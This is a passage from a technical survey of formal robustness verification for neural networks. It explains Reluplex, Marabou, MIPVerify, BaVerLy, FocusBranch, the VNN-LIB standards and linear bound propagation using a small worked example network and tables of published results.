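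Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, combine this with another way of dividing the ball. They start from a linear lower bound on the margin. For each pixel, it is easy to compute how much changing that pixel alone could reduce the bound. The bound's minimum over the whole L0 ball is its value at the original image minus the five largest reductions. This minimum can be found without enumeration, but it is often too low to prove anything.

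FocusBranch improves the bound by restricting where the changes can be. Each subproblem has a set of "focus" pixels and a level l, and allows at most 5 − l changes outside the set. If there are five changes, at least l of them must be in the set. The bound therefore adds the l largest reductions inside the set to the 5 − l largest among all remaining pixels. This total cannot exceed the sum of the five largest reductions overall, and it is often smaller.

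When the bound fails, FocusBranch splits the subproblem in one of two ways. If the set has more than l pixels, FocusBranch uses a covering design to replace it with smaller sets at the same level. For example, the set {1, 3, 7, 8} at level 2 becomes {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, which together contain every pair from the original set. If the set has exactly l pixels, FocusBranch creates a new subproblem for each pixel it could add and raises the level by one. If the bound still fails once five pixels are fixed, FocusBranch passes the subproblem to an exact integer-programming solver. Before starting, FocusBranch samples subproblems to estimate which starting level will be fastest.

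Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each case in the table is one image on one network.

| Pixels that may change | Cases | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 (99.8%) |
| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) |

Deng and colleagues computed these percentages after removing the images that the network misclassified and those with a known adversarial example within the limit, so the percentages are not certified accuracy. They tested the largest network and the only CIFAR-10 network on just ten images each, with a limit of three pixels. With a limit of six pixels, the results ranged from 55 of 62 images on one MNIST network to 4 of 47 on a Fashion-MNIST network.

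At five pixels, the strongest earlier verifier, CoVerD+top-t-GP, proved 375 of the same 740 cases within the same half-hour limit. Part of FocusBranch's advantage comes from processing many subproblems at once on a graphics processor, which the earlier verifier cannot do. Combining the two ways of splitting also helps. On one network, FocusBranch proved 61 of 70 cases with both, 56 with covering designs alone and 49 with the one-pixel-at-a-time method alone.

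### From VNN-LIB 1.0 to 2.0

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) proposed VNN-LIB so that developers of verifiers could share test problems. In version 1.0, the example query is little more than the five assertions, with variables named X_0, Y_1 and so on. By convention, X stands for the input and Y for the output of one unnamed network.

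Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers accepted incompatible variants of the language. Researchers disagree about what it allowed. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic, while Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic operations. Version 1.0 also had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem, so nobody could prove that a solver handled queries correctly.

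Each query was also limited to one network. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into a single ONNX file, which was not the file they would run in practice.

Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard in December 2025 (*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*). The new version has a formal grammar, and each query declares its networks and the type and shape of their inputs and outputs. A query can include several networks, or the same network twice, which some fairness properties need. It can also constrain values in hidden layers. The type `real` in the example lets the solver treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although a computer rounds the numbers when it runs the network.

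Defining what a query means was harder, because the network is in a separate file and ONNX has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes the convolution operator, a basic part of image classifiers, in a single sentence with no mathematical definition. Roy and colleagues avoided this problem by listing what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list. They formalised the whole standard in Agda, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

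The Agda work makes the standard internally consistent, but it does not verify any solver. The exact meaning of a query about an ONNX file also depends on a formal account of ONNX, which a working group has been preparing for part of the format since 2024. The group has not announced a release date.

Solver developers have adopted version 2.0 quickly. Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions, and four in the second track came only in 2.0. The organisers aim to use only version 2.0 next year.

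Cordeiro and colleagues note that the one-line definition of robustness takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB 1.0. Version 2.0 files are not much shorter, because they still need a separate lower and upper bound for each input value, which comes to 1,568 bounds for a 784-pixel image.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

Higher-level languages let people write the property once, without negating it, and leave the long files to a compiler. In Vehicle, the core of the example property would be:

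```
forall x . (forall i . -0.4 <= x ! i <= 0.4) => f x ! 0 > f x ! 1
```

Here `x ! i` means element i of x. The formula would be equally short for an image with 784 pixels.

Vehicle's tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* applies the language to MNIST. The user supplies the network, images, labels and radius as separate inputs, and the compiler creates one property per image. Each property becomes nine queries, one for each digit other than the label. In the tutorial's example, Marabou proves robustness at radius 0.005 around each of the two images. The keyword `foreach` gives a separate result for each image, whereas `forall` would give a single result for the whole dataset, which would be false if robustness failed around any one image.

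Vehicle also converts units. Networks usually take rescaled inputs, so a radius in the original units must be converted before it is used with the network. Daggitt and colleagues call the general problem the embedding gap. Their example is a network that steers a car in a cross-wind. The specification covers sensor readings within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road, and the compiler turns this into network inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. The output condition has an upper and a lower limit, so its negation gives two queries. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

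Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translation into queries is correct. But Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can, and it rejects non-linear constraints and reports where they arose.

CAISAR, which Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) describe in *The CAISAR Platform*, also expands a property over a dataset into conditions on its individual images, but it can send them to nine verification tools. If VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express part of a specification, CAISAR moves that part into the network by adding nodes to its graph. For example, it can add the arithmetic that rescales the inputs, so the user can write the property in the original units.

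The extra nodes can make verification much slower. Alberti and colleagues tested this on ten properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks previously analyzed with Reluplex. One solver, PyRAT, settled six in their usual form but only two when CAISAR added the rescaling, and ran out of time on the rest.

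## Exact checking by case analysis and integer programming

Apart from its ReLUs, a network does only linear arithmetic. A ReLU with input z and output h is either on, with h = z and z ≥ 0, or off, with h = 0 and z ≤ 0. These conditions are linear, so fixing every ReLU as on or off turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves linear programs quickly.

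### One linear program per pattern

A ReLU is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive within the ball. A verifier has to consider both cases for each unstable ReLU, but only one for a stable ReLU, whose input keeps the same sign throughout the ball. With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2^n on/off patterns, each with its own linear program.

In the example network, the ReLU inputs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. In the ball of radius 0.4 around (0, 0), both range from −0.8 to 0.8, so both ReLUs are unstable and there are four activation patterns. These are the same four cases that gave the minimum margin of 1 − 2ε, written here as linear programs.

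| h1 | h2 | Extra conditions | Score of B | Largest score of B | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| on | off | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 0.8, at (0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 |
| off | on | z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 0.8, at (0.4, −0.4) | 0.2 |
| on | on | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 0.8, wherever x1 = 0.4 | 0.2 |

The minimum margin is 0.2, so the classifier outputs A throughout the ball. A ball of radius 0.2 around (−0.5, 0) would take less work to check, because z1 and z2 both stay between −0.9 and −0.1, so both ReLUs are off and a single activation pattern covers the whole ball.

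Four linear programs are easy to solve, but 300 unstable ReLUs would give about 2 × 10^90 patterns. Many of these patterns may be empty. For example, if 300 ReLUs in one layer read two inputs, each switches along a straight line, and 300 lines cut the plane into at most 45,151 regions. A verifier still has to identify the empty patterns without trying them all.

### Reluplex

General-purpose logic solvers can work through the patterns by treating each ReLU as either on or off, but Katz and colleagues found this practical only for very small networks. Their algorithm, Reluplex ("ReLU with Simplex"), delays choosing between on and off for as long as possible.

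It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable. The values always satisfy the equations, but some may lie outside their bounds. At each step the algorithm moves one such value back within its bounds and adjusts the values that depend on it. If a value is out of bounds and no adjustment can move it back, the constraints have no solution.

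Reluplex treats z and h as two separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. It then repeats these steps:

1. If any value is out of bounds, correct it as simplex would.
2. If all values are within bounds, look for a ReLU whose h differs from max(0, z), and repair it by changing z or h. This may push another value out of bounds, in which case return to step 1.
3. If the same ReLU has needed five corrections, split the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off.
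4. Answer "sat" as soon as every bound and every ReLU holds. Answer "unsat" if every case ends in a contradiction.

Here is one possible run on the example network at radius 0.6, where the goal is to find an input on which B scores at least 1. All values start at 0.

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | B | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B is below 1 |
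| Raise B to 1 by raising h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | h1 should be 0 |
| Raise z1 to match h1, which raises x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | x1 is above 0.6 |
| Lower x1 to 0.6 and raise x2 to keep z1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | h2 should be 0.2 |
| Raise h2 to match z2, which raises B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | nothing |

The run ends with the counterexample (0.6, 0.4), and it never had to decide whether a ReLU was on or off.

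If no counterexample exists, repairs alone can go on forever. Splitting guarantees that the search ends, but tighter bounds often make splitting unnecessary. At radius 0.4, z1 is at most 0.8, so h1 is too. For B to reach 1, h2 must then be at least 0.2, so the second ReLU must be on. The same argument shows that the first must be on. Only one of the four on/off patterns remains, and in that pattern B = 2x1, which is at most 0.8. B therefore cannot reach 1, and the solver returns "unsat" without a split.

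Katz and colleagues tightened bounds in this way throughout the search. They found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest. They also traced each contradiction back to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, the solver can undo the last three at once without exploring their other cases.

### The first Reluplex experiments

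The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues tested in 2017 each have five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. The researchers first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple properties that had a solution, with a four-hour limit for each property. Reluplex solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. Two of the four logic solvers solved two each, and the other two solved none. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, solved three in a second each and ran out of time on the other five. The researchers found from its logs that Gurobi was fast when it needed no case splits and timed out whenever it did.

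They then checked local robustness on one of the networks. The table gives the results for three of the five inputs, with times in seconds.

| L∞ radius | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | robust, 57 | robust, 1 | robust, 6 |
| 0.025 | robust, 609 | robust, 53 | robust, 221 |
| 0.05 | counterexample, 24 | robust, 99 | robust, 1,331 |
| 0.075 | counterexample, 239 | robust, 436 | robust, 4,344 |
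| 0.1 | counterexample, 135 | robust, 863 | robust, 14,560 |

Proofs took longer as the radius grew. For input 5, increasing the radius tenfold raised the proof time from six seconds to about four hours, a factor of more than 2,000. One likely reason is that a larger ball makes more ReLUs unstable.

Other properties covered much larger input regions. One concerned the network's advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on four. The proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of 2^300 cases. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, far below the 300 that a complete pattern would need.

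### What Marabou 2.0 changed

Researchers still build on Reluplex, as in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a new implementation of the same algorithm, but its developers had replaced the repair procedure by version 2.0, which Wu, Isac and colleagues describe in *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

Reluplex repairs one ReLU constraint at a time, and a repair can break another constraint. DeepSoI, Marabou's new default procedure, tries to reduce the total amount by which all the ReLU constraints are violated. If the total reaches zero, it has found a solution. If it stops making progress, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total.

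Splits also require less computation than before, because Marabou now prepares the equations in advance so that a split only changes the bounds on some variables. In the developers' measurements, this more than halved the running time of the simplex engine. Marabou also recomputes bounds through the whole network whenever it enters a new case. The first version supported only ReLU and maximum functions, while version 2.0 handles more than ten kinds of non-linear constraint. It can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi as an integer program, because some queries that are slow for one method are fast for the other.

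Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, allowing one processor core and one hour per query. Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

### One ReLU as four inequalities

Integer programming puts all the on/off patterns into a single problem. For each unstable ReLU, Tjeng and colleagues add a binary variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. If z is known to lie between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, these four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

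- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the first gives h = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, as it should when the ReLU is off. The fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which holds because z is never below l.

Now suppose a = 1. The fourth inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with the second, this gives h = z, so the first requires z ≥ 0. The third becomes h ≤ u, which holds anyway.

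The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the example network at radius 0.4, l = −0.8 and u = 0.8 for both ReLUs. The program is to maximise h1 + h2 subject to:

- x1 and x2 lie between −0.4 and 0.4
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ 0.8a1 and h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 0.8(1 − a1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, h2 ≤ 0.8a2 and h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 0.8(1 − a2)
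- a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1

The four settings of a1 and a2 reproduce the four patterns, so the maximum is again 0.8. One solution is the corner (0.4, 0.4) with a1 = 1 and a2 = 0. The minimum margin is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the network is robust.

Solvers usually begin with the relaxation, an easier problem in which a1 and a2 can take any value between 0 and 1. This is a linear program. Its solutions include x = (0.4, 0) with a1 = a2 = 0.75, where the inequalities allow h1 and h2 both to be as large as 0.6. At those values, B's score is 1.2 and the margin is −0.2.

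This negative margin doesn't settle whether the classifier is robust, because the real ReLUs output 0.4 each at (0.4, 0), so B scores 0.8 there and A wins. The relaxation lets h be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l), here z/2 + 0.4, which exceeds the true output everywhere except at the two ends of the range. To get the exact answer, the solver must force the binary variables to 0 or 1, which it does by splitting into cases and bounding each one.

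In this example, the relaxation proves robustness only for radii below 1/3, although the true radius is 0.5. Tjeng and colleagues found a larger gap on small MNIST networks, where the best L∞ radius that incomplete verifiers could prove was less than half the true one.

### Why the bounds matter

Any valid values of l and u give the same exact answer, but they strongly affect how hard it is to find. If l = −10 and u = 10 in the example, the integer program still gives a margin of 0.2, but the relaxation lets B score 10.4, so the relaxed margin drops from −0.2 to −9.4. When the bound on each case is this weak, a solver has to split far more often before it can rule any case out.

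Bounds that are too tight are worse, because they exclude real inputs. At radius 0.6, z1 and z2 can reach 1.2. If a faulty program set u = 0.4, the inequalities would limit B to 0.8 and the solver would report that the network is robust, even though (0.6, 0.6) is a counterexample.

Tight bounds also reduce the number of binary variables. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the ReLU is stable and needs none. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify, starts with bounds that are quick to compute and moves to slower, tighter ones only if the sign of a ReLU's input is still uncertain. The same bounds can rule out a rival class if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other class.

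To measure the effect, they removed one feature at a time. They tested on an MNIST digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, at an L∞ radius of 0.1.

| Version of MIPVerify | Mean time per image | Timed out |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 3.52 s | 0% |
| always computes the costlier bounds | 7.77 s | 0% |
| computes bounds for all valid images, not only the ball | 57.96 s | 0.47% |
| replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u | 4,598.15 s | 3% |

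(The third row leaves out about an hour spent computing bounds that the verifier can reuse for every image.) The last version resembles three earlier integer-programming verifiers, and it was about 1,300 times slower than the complete version. The complete version took 3.52 seconds, with 3.44 spent computing bounds and 0.08 solving the integer program. Because speed depends so much on how the problem is set up, Gurobi's failures in the 2017 comparison do not show that integer programming is unsuitable for networks.

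### What MIPVerify could settle

Tjeng and colleagues reported that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest perturbation that makes an MNIST network choose a given wrong class. They then ran it on the MNIST test set at an L∞ radius of 0.1, with a solver time limit of 20 minutes per image. In the table, "refuted" includes images that the network misclassifies without perturbation, and the two middle columns are averages per image.

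| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rival classes ruled out by bounds | Mean time | Proved robust | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large convolutional, trained for provable bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46 s | 97.26% | 2.73% | 0.01% |
| small convolutional, trained for provable bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 s | 95.62% | 4.38% | 0% |
| small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 136 s | 92.79% | 4.21% | 3.00% |
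| two layers of 200, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 of 9 | 3.7 s | 90.26% | 9.74% | 0% |
| one layer of 500, trained for a different kind of bound | 500 | 298 | 0 of 9 | 312 s | 69.19% | 14.36% | 16.45% |

Network size is a poor predictor of verification time here. The largest network was quicker to verify than one with about a hundredth as many ReLUs, because over 99% of its ReLUs were stable and the bounds ruled out most rival classes. Of the two small convolutional networks, which have the same design, the one trained on adversarial examples took nearly 40 times as long to verify.

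MIPVerify settled every image for two of these networks, which gave their exact certified accuracy at that radius. Each full run took about ten hours on eight processors. MIPVerify also found non-robust images that attacks missed. On small convolutional networks trained for provable bounds at different radii, PGD refuted 4.11% of the images at radius 0.1, where the true figure was 4.38%, and 39.22% at radius 0.4, where it was 48.98%.

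The largest network in these experiments was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs. MIPVerify reached the time limit on only 0.31% of the images at a radius of 8/255. But the network misclassified 72.93% of the images without any perturbation, so there was no robustness to prove for most of them.

### Verifying several balls together

Computing certified accuracy requires a separate answer for each test image, but the network often processes similar images in nearly the same way. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) use this similarity to reduce computation in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Their verifier, BaVerLy, builds on MIPVerify and is also sound and complete.

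BaVerLy analyses each ball in a group separately up to a middle layer and records the range of every value there. From that layer on, it checks the whole group with one integer program. The program has a binary variable for each ball, and exactly one of these variables must be 1, which keeps the solver within the ranges of a single ball at a time. Merging the balls at the input would not work well, because even the closest pair of MNIST test images is 0.33 apart in L∞ distance, much more than a typical radius, so a box around both balls would contain many images that belong to neither.

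If the program has no solution, every ball in the group is robust. If it has one, the variable that equals 1 shows which ball the solution corresponds to. BaVerLy checks that ball on its own, reusing the bounds already computed, and continues with the rest of the group.

The separate check is necessary because the recorded ranges allow combinations of values that no input produces. Suppose two balls of radius 0.1 in the example network, around (−0.3, 0) and (0.35, 0), are merged after the ReLUs. In the first ball, h1 and h2 are both 0. In the second, each ranges from 0.15 to 0.55, so the joint program finds h1 = h2 = 0.55, where B scores 1.1, although no input in the ball produces both values at once. Checking the second ball on its own gives B = 2x1, which is at most 0.9, and shows that the ball is robust.

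BaVerLy runs each image through the network, records which ReLUs are on, and groups images with similar patterns. A ReLU that is on for one image and off for another is always unstable for the pair, so grouping similar patterns tends to reduce the number of cases. BaVerLy also learns during the run which group sizes settle the most balls per second.

The table compares it with MIPVerify on 100 images of the digit 1 for each of four MNIST networks.

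| Network | ReLUs | L∞ radius | Proved robust | MIPVerify | BaVerLy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium convolutional | 5,704 | 0.03 | 100 of 100 | 36.4 h | 14.1 h |
| small convolutional | 3,604 | 0.05 | 98 of 100 | 2.3 h | 1.0 h |
| five layers of 100 | 500 | 0.03 | 96 of 100 | 23.6 h | 5.8 h |
| six layers of 100 | 600 | 0.03 | 92 of 100 | 33.9 h | 12.8 h |

BaVerLy was 2.3 times faster on average and up to 4.1 times faster across all the classes and networks in this experiment, including a CIFAR-10 network. Grouping helps less when many balls are not robust, since each of those needs its own check. For the digit 2, 12% to 15% of the correctly classified images were not robust on three of the four MNIST networks, and BaVerLy was only 1.4 to 1.7 times faster on those three.

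### Building a logical formula into a network

None of these methods is fast on every query, and complexity theory gives a reason to expect that none can be. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the input and output is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a "yes" quickly if given a short certificate. "Quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the size of the question. A question in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP.

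The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic problem already known to be NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three conditions joined by "or", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, build networks from such formulas. A formula of this kind is:

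(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (not q or r or s)

Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not p" becomes 1 − p. A clause becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − t), where t is the sum of its three conditions. This is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise, since the ReLU keeps the value at 1 when several conditions are true. The network adds up the clauses, and the formula is satisfied if the total is 3. For example, if p, q and s are true and r is false, every clause is 1. If s is also false, the last clause is 0 and the total is 2.

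However, a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, each clause has t = 1.5 and counts as satisfied, whatever the formula. To force each input x close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues added a small component that computes ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ) for a tiny δ, and they required the result to lie between 0 and δ. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that this excludes no value of x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, for instance, the result is 0, which is allowed. They replaced the component with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues repaired their proof in a different way.

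A later version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), gives a construction with a single hidden layer, and it is easy to turn into a robustness question. Let A always score 2, which is half the number of variables, and let the score of B be:

|p − ½| + |q − ½| + |r − ½| + |s − ½| − (the sum of ReLU(1 − t) over the three clauses)

Two ReLUs compute each absolute value, so the network has 11 ReLUs. The norm ball is the L∞ ball of radius ½ around the point where every input is ½. B scores 0 at the centre. Its score in the ball is at most 2, and it reaches 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. Since a tie counts as a counterexample, the network is robust exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every such network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

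It remains to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, but they did not show that its numbers can always be written with few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on/off pattern, which needs one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, solving a linear program quickly shows whether any input fits it. The same argument shows that the problem is easy when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because the number of patterns is then limited too.

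### What NP-completeness implies in practice

No complete verifier can be fast on all networks unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and constants are all drawn from one negative value, zero and one positive value.

But the theorem concerns the worst case, and training does not normally produce networks that encode hard logical formulas. The largest MNIST network in Tjeng and colleagues' table had 312 unstable ReLUs on average, which allows about 10^94 patterns, but MIPVerify took 46 seconds per image. The theorem also does not rule out fast incomplete verifiers, since they can return "unknown".

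A query can be hard even when the network has few ReLUs. The network with one layer of 500 units had slightly fewer unstable ReLUs than the largest network, but its queries took almost seven times as long and left 16.45% of the images undecided.

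## Bounding the output and splitting into cases

Any positive lower bound on the minimum margin is enough to prove robustness, and computing one usually takes much less work than finding the exact minimum. If the bound is negative, robustness remains undecided, and the verifier can compute a tighter bound or split the problem into cases and bound each one.

### Interval arithmetic

The simplest bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, layer by layer. The upper bound of a weighted sum is the sum of its terms' upper bounds, and a ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). On the example network, this is the rough argument from earlier. In the ball of radius ε around (0, 0), the input of each ReLU lies between −2ε and 2ε, so the score of B lies between 0 and 4ε. The margin is therefore at least 1 − 4ε, which proves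 robustness only for radii below 1/4, half the true radius.

The gap comes from treating h1 and h2 as independent, not from unstable ReLUs. Around (1, 0), for example, both ReLUs stay on at every radius up to 0.5, so the score of B is exactly 2x1 and class B has the higher score for every radius below 0.5. Interval arithmetic computes a lower bound of 1 − 2ε for each of h1 and h2 and adds the two, so it proves this only for radii below 0.25.

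### Linear bounds and backward substitution

Tighter methods bound each value by a linear formula in the inputs instead of a number. Linear layers cause no difficulty, since a linear formula of linear formulas is still linear. An unstable ReLU, with input z between a negative l and a positive u, satisfies three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The linear constraints on a ReLU with input z and output h enclose a triangle on a graph of h against z. The mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle when its binary variable can take fractional values. A linear program can minimise the margin over all the triangles at once, but this is slow for large networks.

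Faster methods keep only one upper line and one lower line for each ReLU. Some use zonotopes, which are shapes described by a centre plus a sum of terms, each scaled by its own variable between −1 and 1. Values that share a variable vary together, which intervals cannot express. Zonotope methods make the two lines parallel, with slope λ = u/(u − l). With l = −2ε and u = 2ε, the slope is 1/2 and each h lies between z/2 and z/2 + ε. The score of B then lies between x1 and x1 + 2ε, and therefore between −ε and 3ε. The upper limit is better than the interval one, but the lower limit is worse, because B can never score below 0.

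The closely related methods DeepPoly and CROWN use the same upper line but allow a lower line h ≥ αz with any slope α from 0 to 1. A common rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, to minimize the area between the lines. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, also gives bounds for smooth functions such as the sigmoid.

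CROWN bounds the margin by working backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a linear formula in the outputs of the last ReLU layer.
2. Replace each ReLU output h with one of its lines. Use the upper line if h has a negative coefficient and the lower line if it has a positive one, so that the formula can only get smaller.
3. Replace each z with its formula in the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
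4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs are left, then minimise the formula over the ball.

The last step is easy. Over an L∞ ball, the minimum of a linear formula is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of its coefficients, ignoring their signs. For the example network at (0, 0), the procedure gives:

margin = 1 − h1 − h2
≥ 1 − (z1/2 + ε) − (z2/2 + ε)
= 1 − 2ε − (z1 + z2)/2
= 1 − 2ε − x1
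≥ 1 − 3ε

This proves robustness for radii below 1/3. It improves on intervals because x2 cancels in the fourth line. The remaining error comes from the upper lines, which each lie ε above the true ReLU at z = 0. The same procedure works for an L2 ball, where z1 and z2 range over ±√2 ε. The bound becomes 1 − (1 + √2)ε, which proves robustness for radii up to about 0.41.

Step 2 requires l and u for every ReLU. The verifier finds them by running the same procedure with z in place of the margin, starting from the first layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note in *Beta-CROWN* (2021) that CROWN can be a few orders of magnitude faster than a linear-programming verifier because, unlike linear-programming solvers, it runs well on graphics processors.

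### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

If the margin has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. If the margin at the centre is m, it stays positive at every distance below m/L. After computing L once, a verifier can certify a radius around any input by running the network and dividing the margin by L.

For the example network and L∞ distances, the exact constant is 2. The margin at (0, 0) is 1, so the radius is 1/2, which is the true value.

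Finding the exact constant means finding the steepest of the network's linear pieces, which again requires case analysis. A faster alternative is to multiply one number per layer. For L∞ distances, the number for a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its matrix, and for a ReLU layer it is 1. The first layer of the example has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its number is 2. The margin is 1 − h1 − h2, so the second layer's number is also 2. The product is 4 and the proved radius is 1/4. The product is too large because it treats h1 and h2 as both changing at the full rate in the same direction, which no single move can cause. In deep networks such errors multiply, which is one reason to design and train networks specifically for Lipschitz certificates, as Hu and colleagues did.

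Even an exact Lipschitz constant can give too small a radius, because the bound uses the steepest slope everywhere. Near (−0.5, 0), both ReLUs are off and the margin is flat, so the true radius is larger than at the origin.

| Method | Radius proved around (0, 0) | Radius proved around (−0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, product of layers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Intervals | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Linear bounds | 0.33 | 0.58 |
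| Lipschitz, exact constant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True radius | 0.50 | 0.75 |

### The convex relaxation barrier

Once l and u are fixed, the triangle is the smallest convex region that contains every possible pair of z and h. Choosing better lines can therefore improve the bound only up to a limit, which is 1/3 at (0, 0) in the example. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that zonotope methods, CROWN, DeepPoly and several methods based on dual problems belong to one framework, and that none can give a better bound than the linear program over all the triangles.

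They then measured how good that best possible bound is. They solved linear programs for the margin and for the bounds of every hidden neuron, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives some results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each. The figures are percentages of test images on which the network is wrong or has an adversarial example. An attack gives a lower limit on this percentage, and a verifier gives an upper limit.

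| Training and L∞ radius | Attack (lower limit) | Exact solver, one-hour limit | Best triangle relaxation (upper limit) | Fast linear bounds (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 to 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| on adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| for provable bounds, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

For the network trained on adversarial examples, the exact solver proved at least 65% of the images robust. The best triangle relaxation proved only 38%, not much more than the fast bounds' 29%. The gap almost disappears for the network trained for provable bounds, so Salman and colleagues say that the barrier need not matter to someone who can choose how to train the network.

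In a test on ten MNIST images, the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest radius at which the relaxations could prove robustness, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The true radius lies between the two, so part of this gap may come from the attack missing smaller perturbations that change the output.

### Relaxing more than one value at a time

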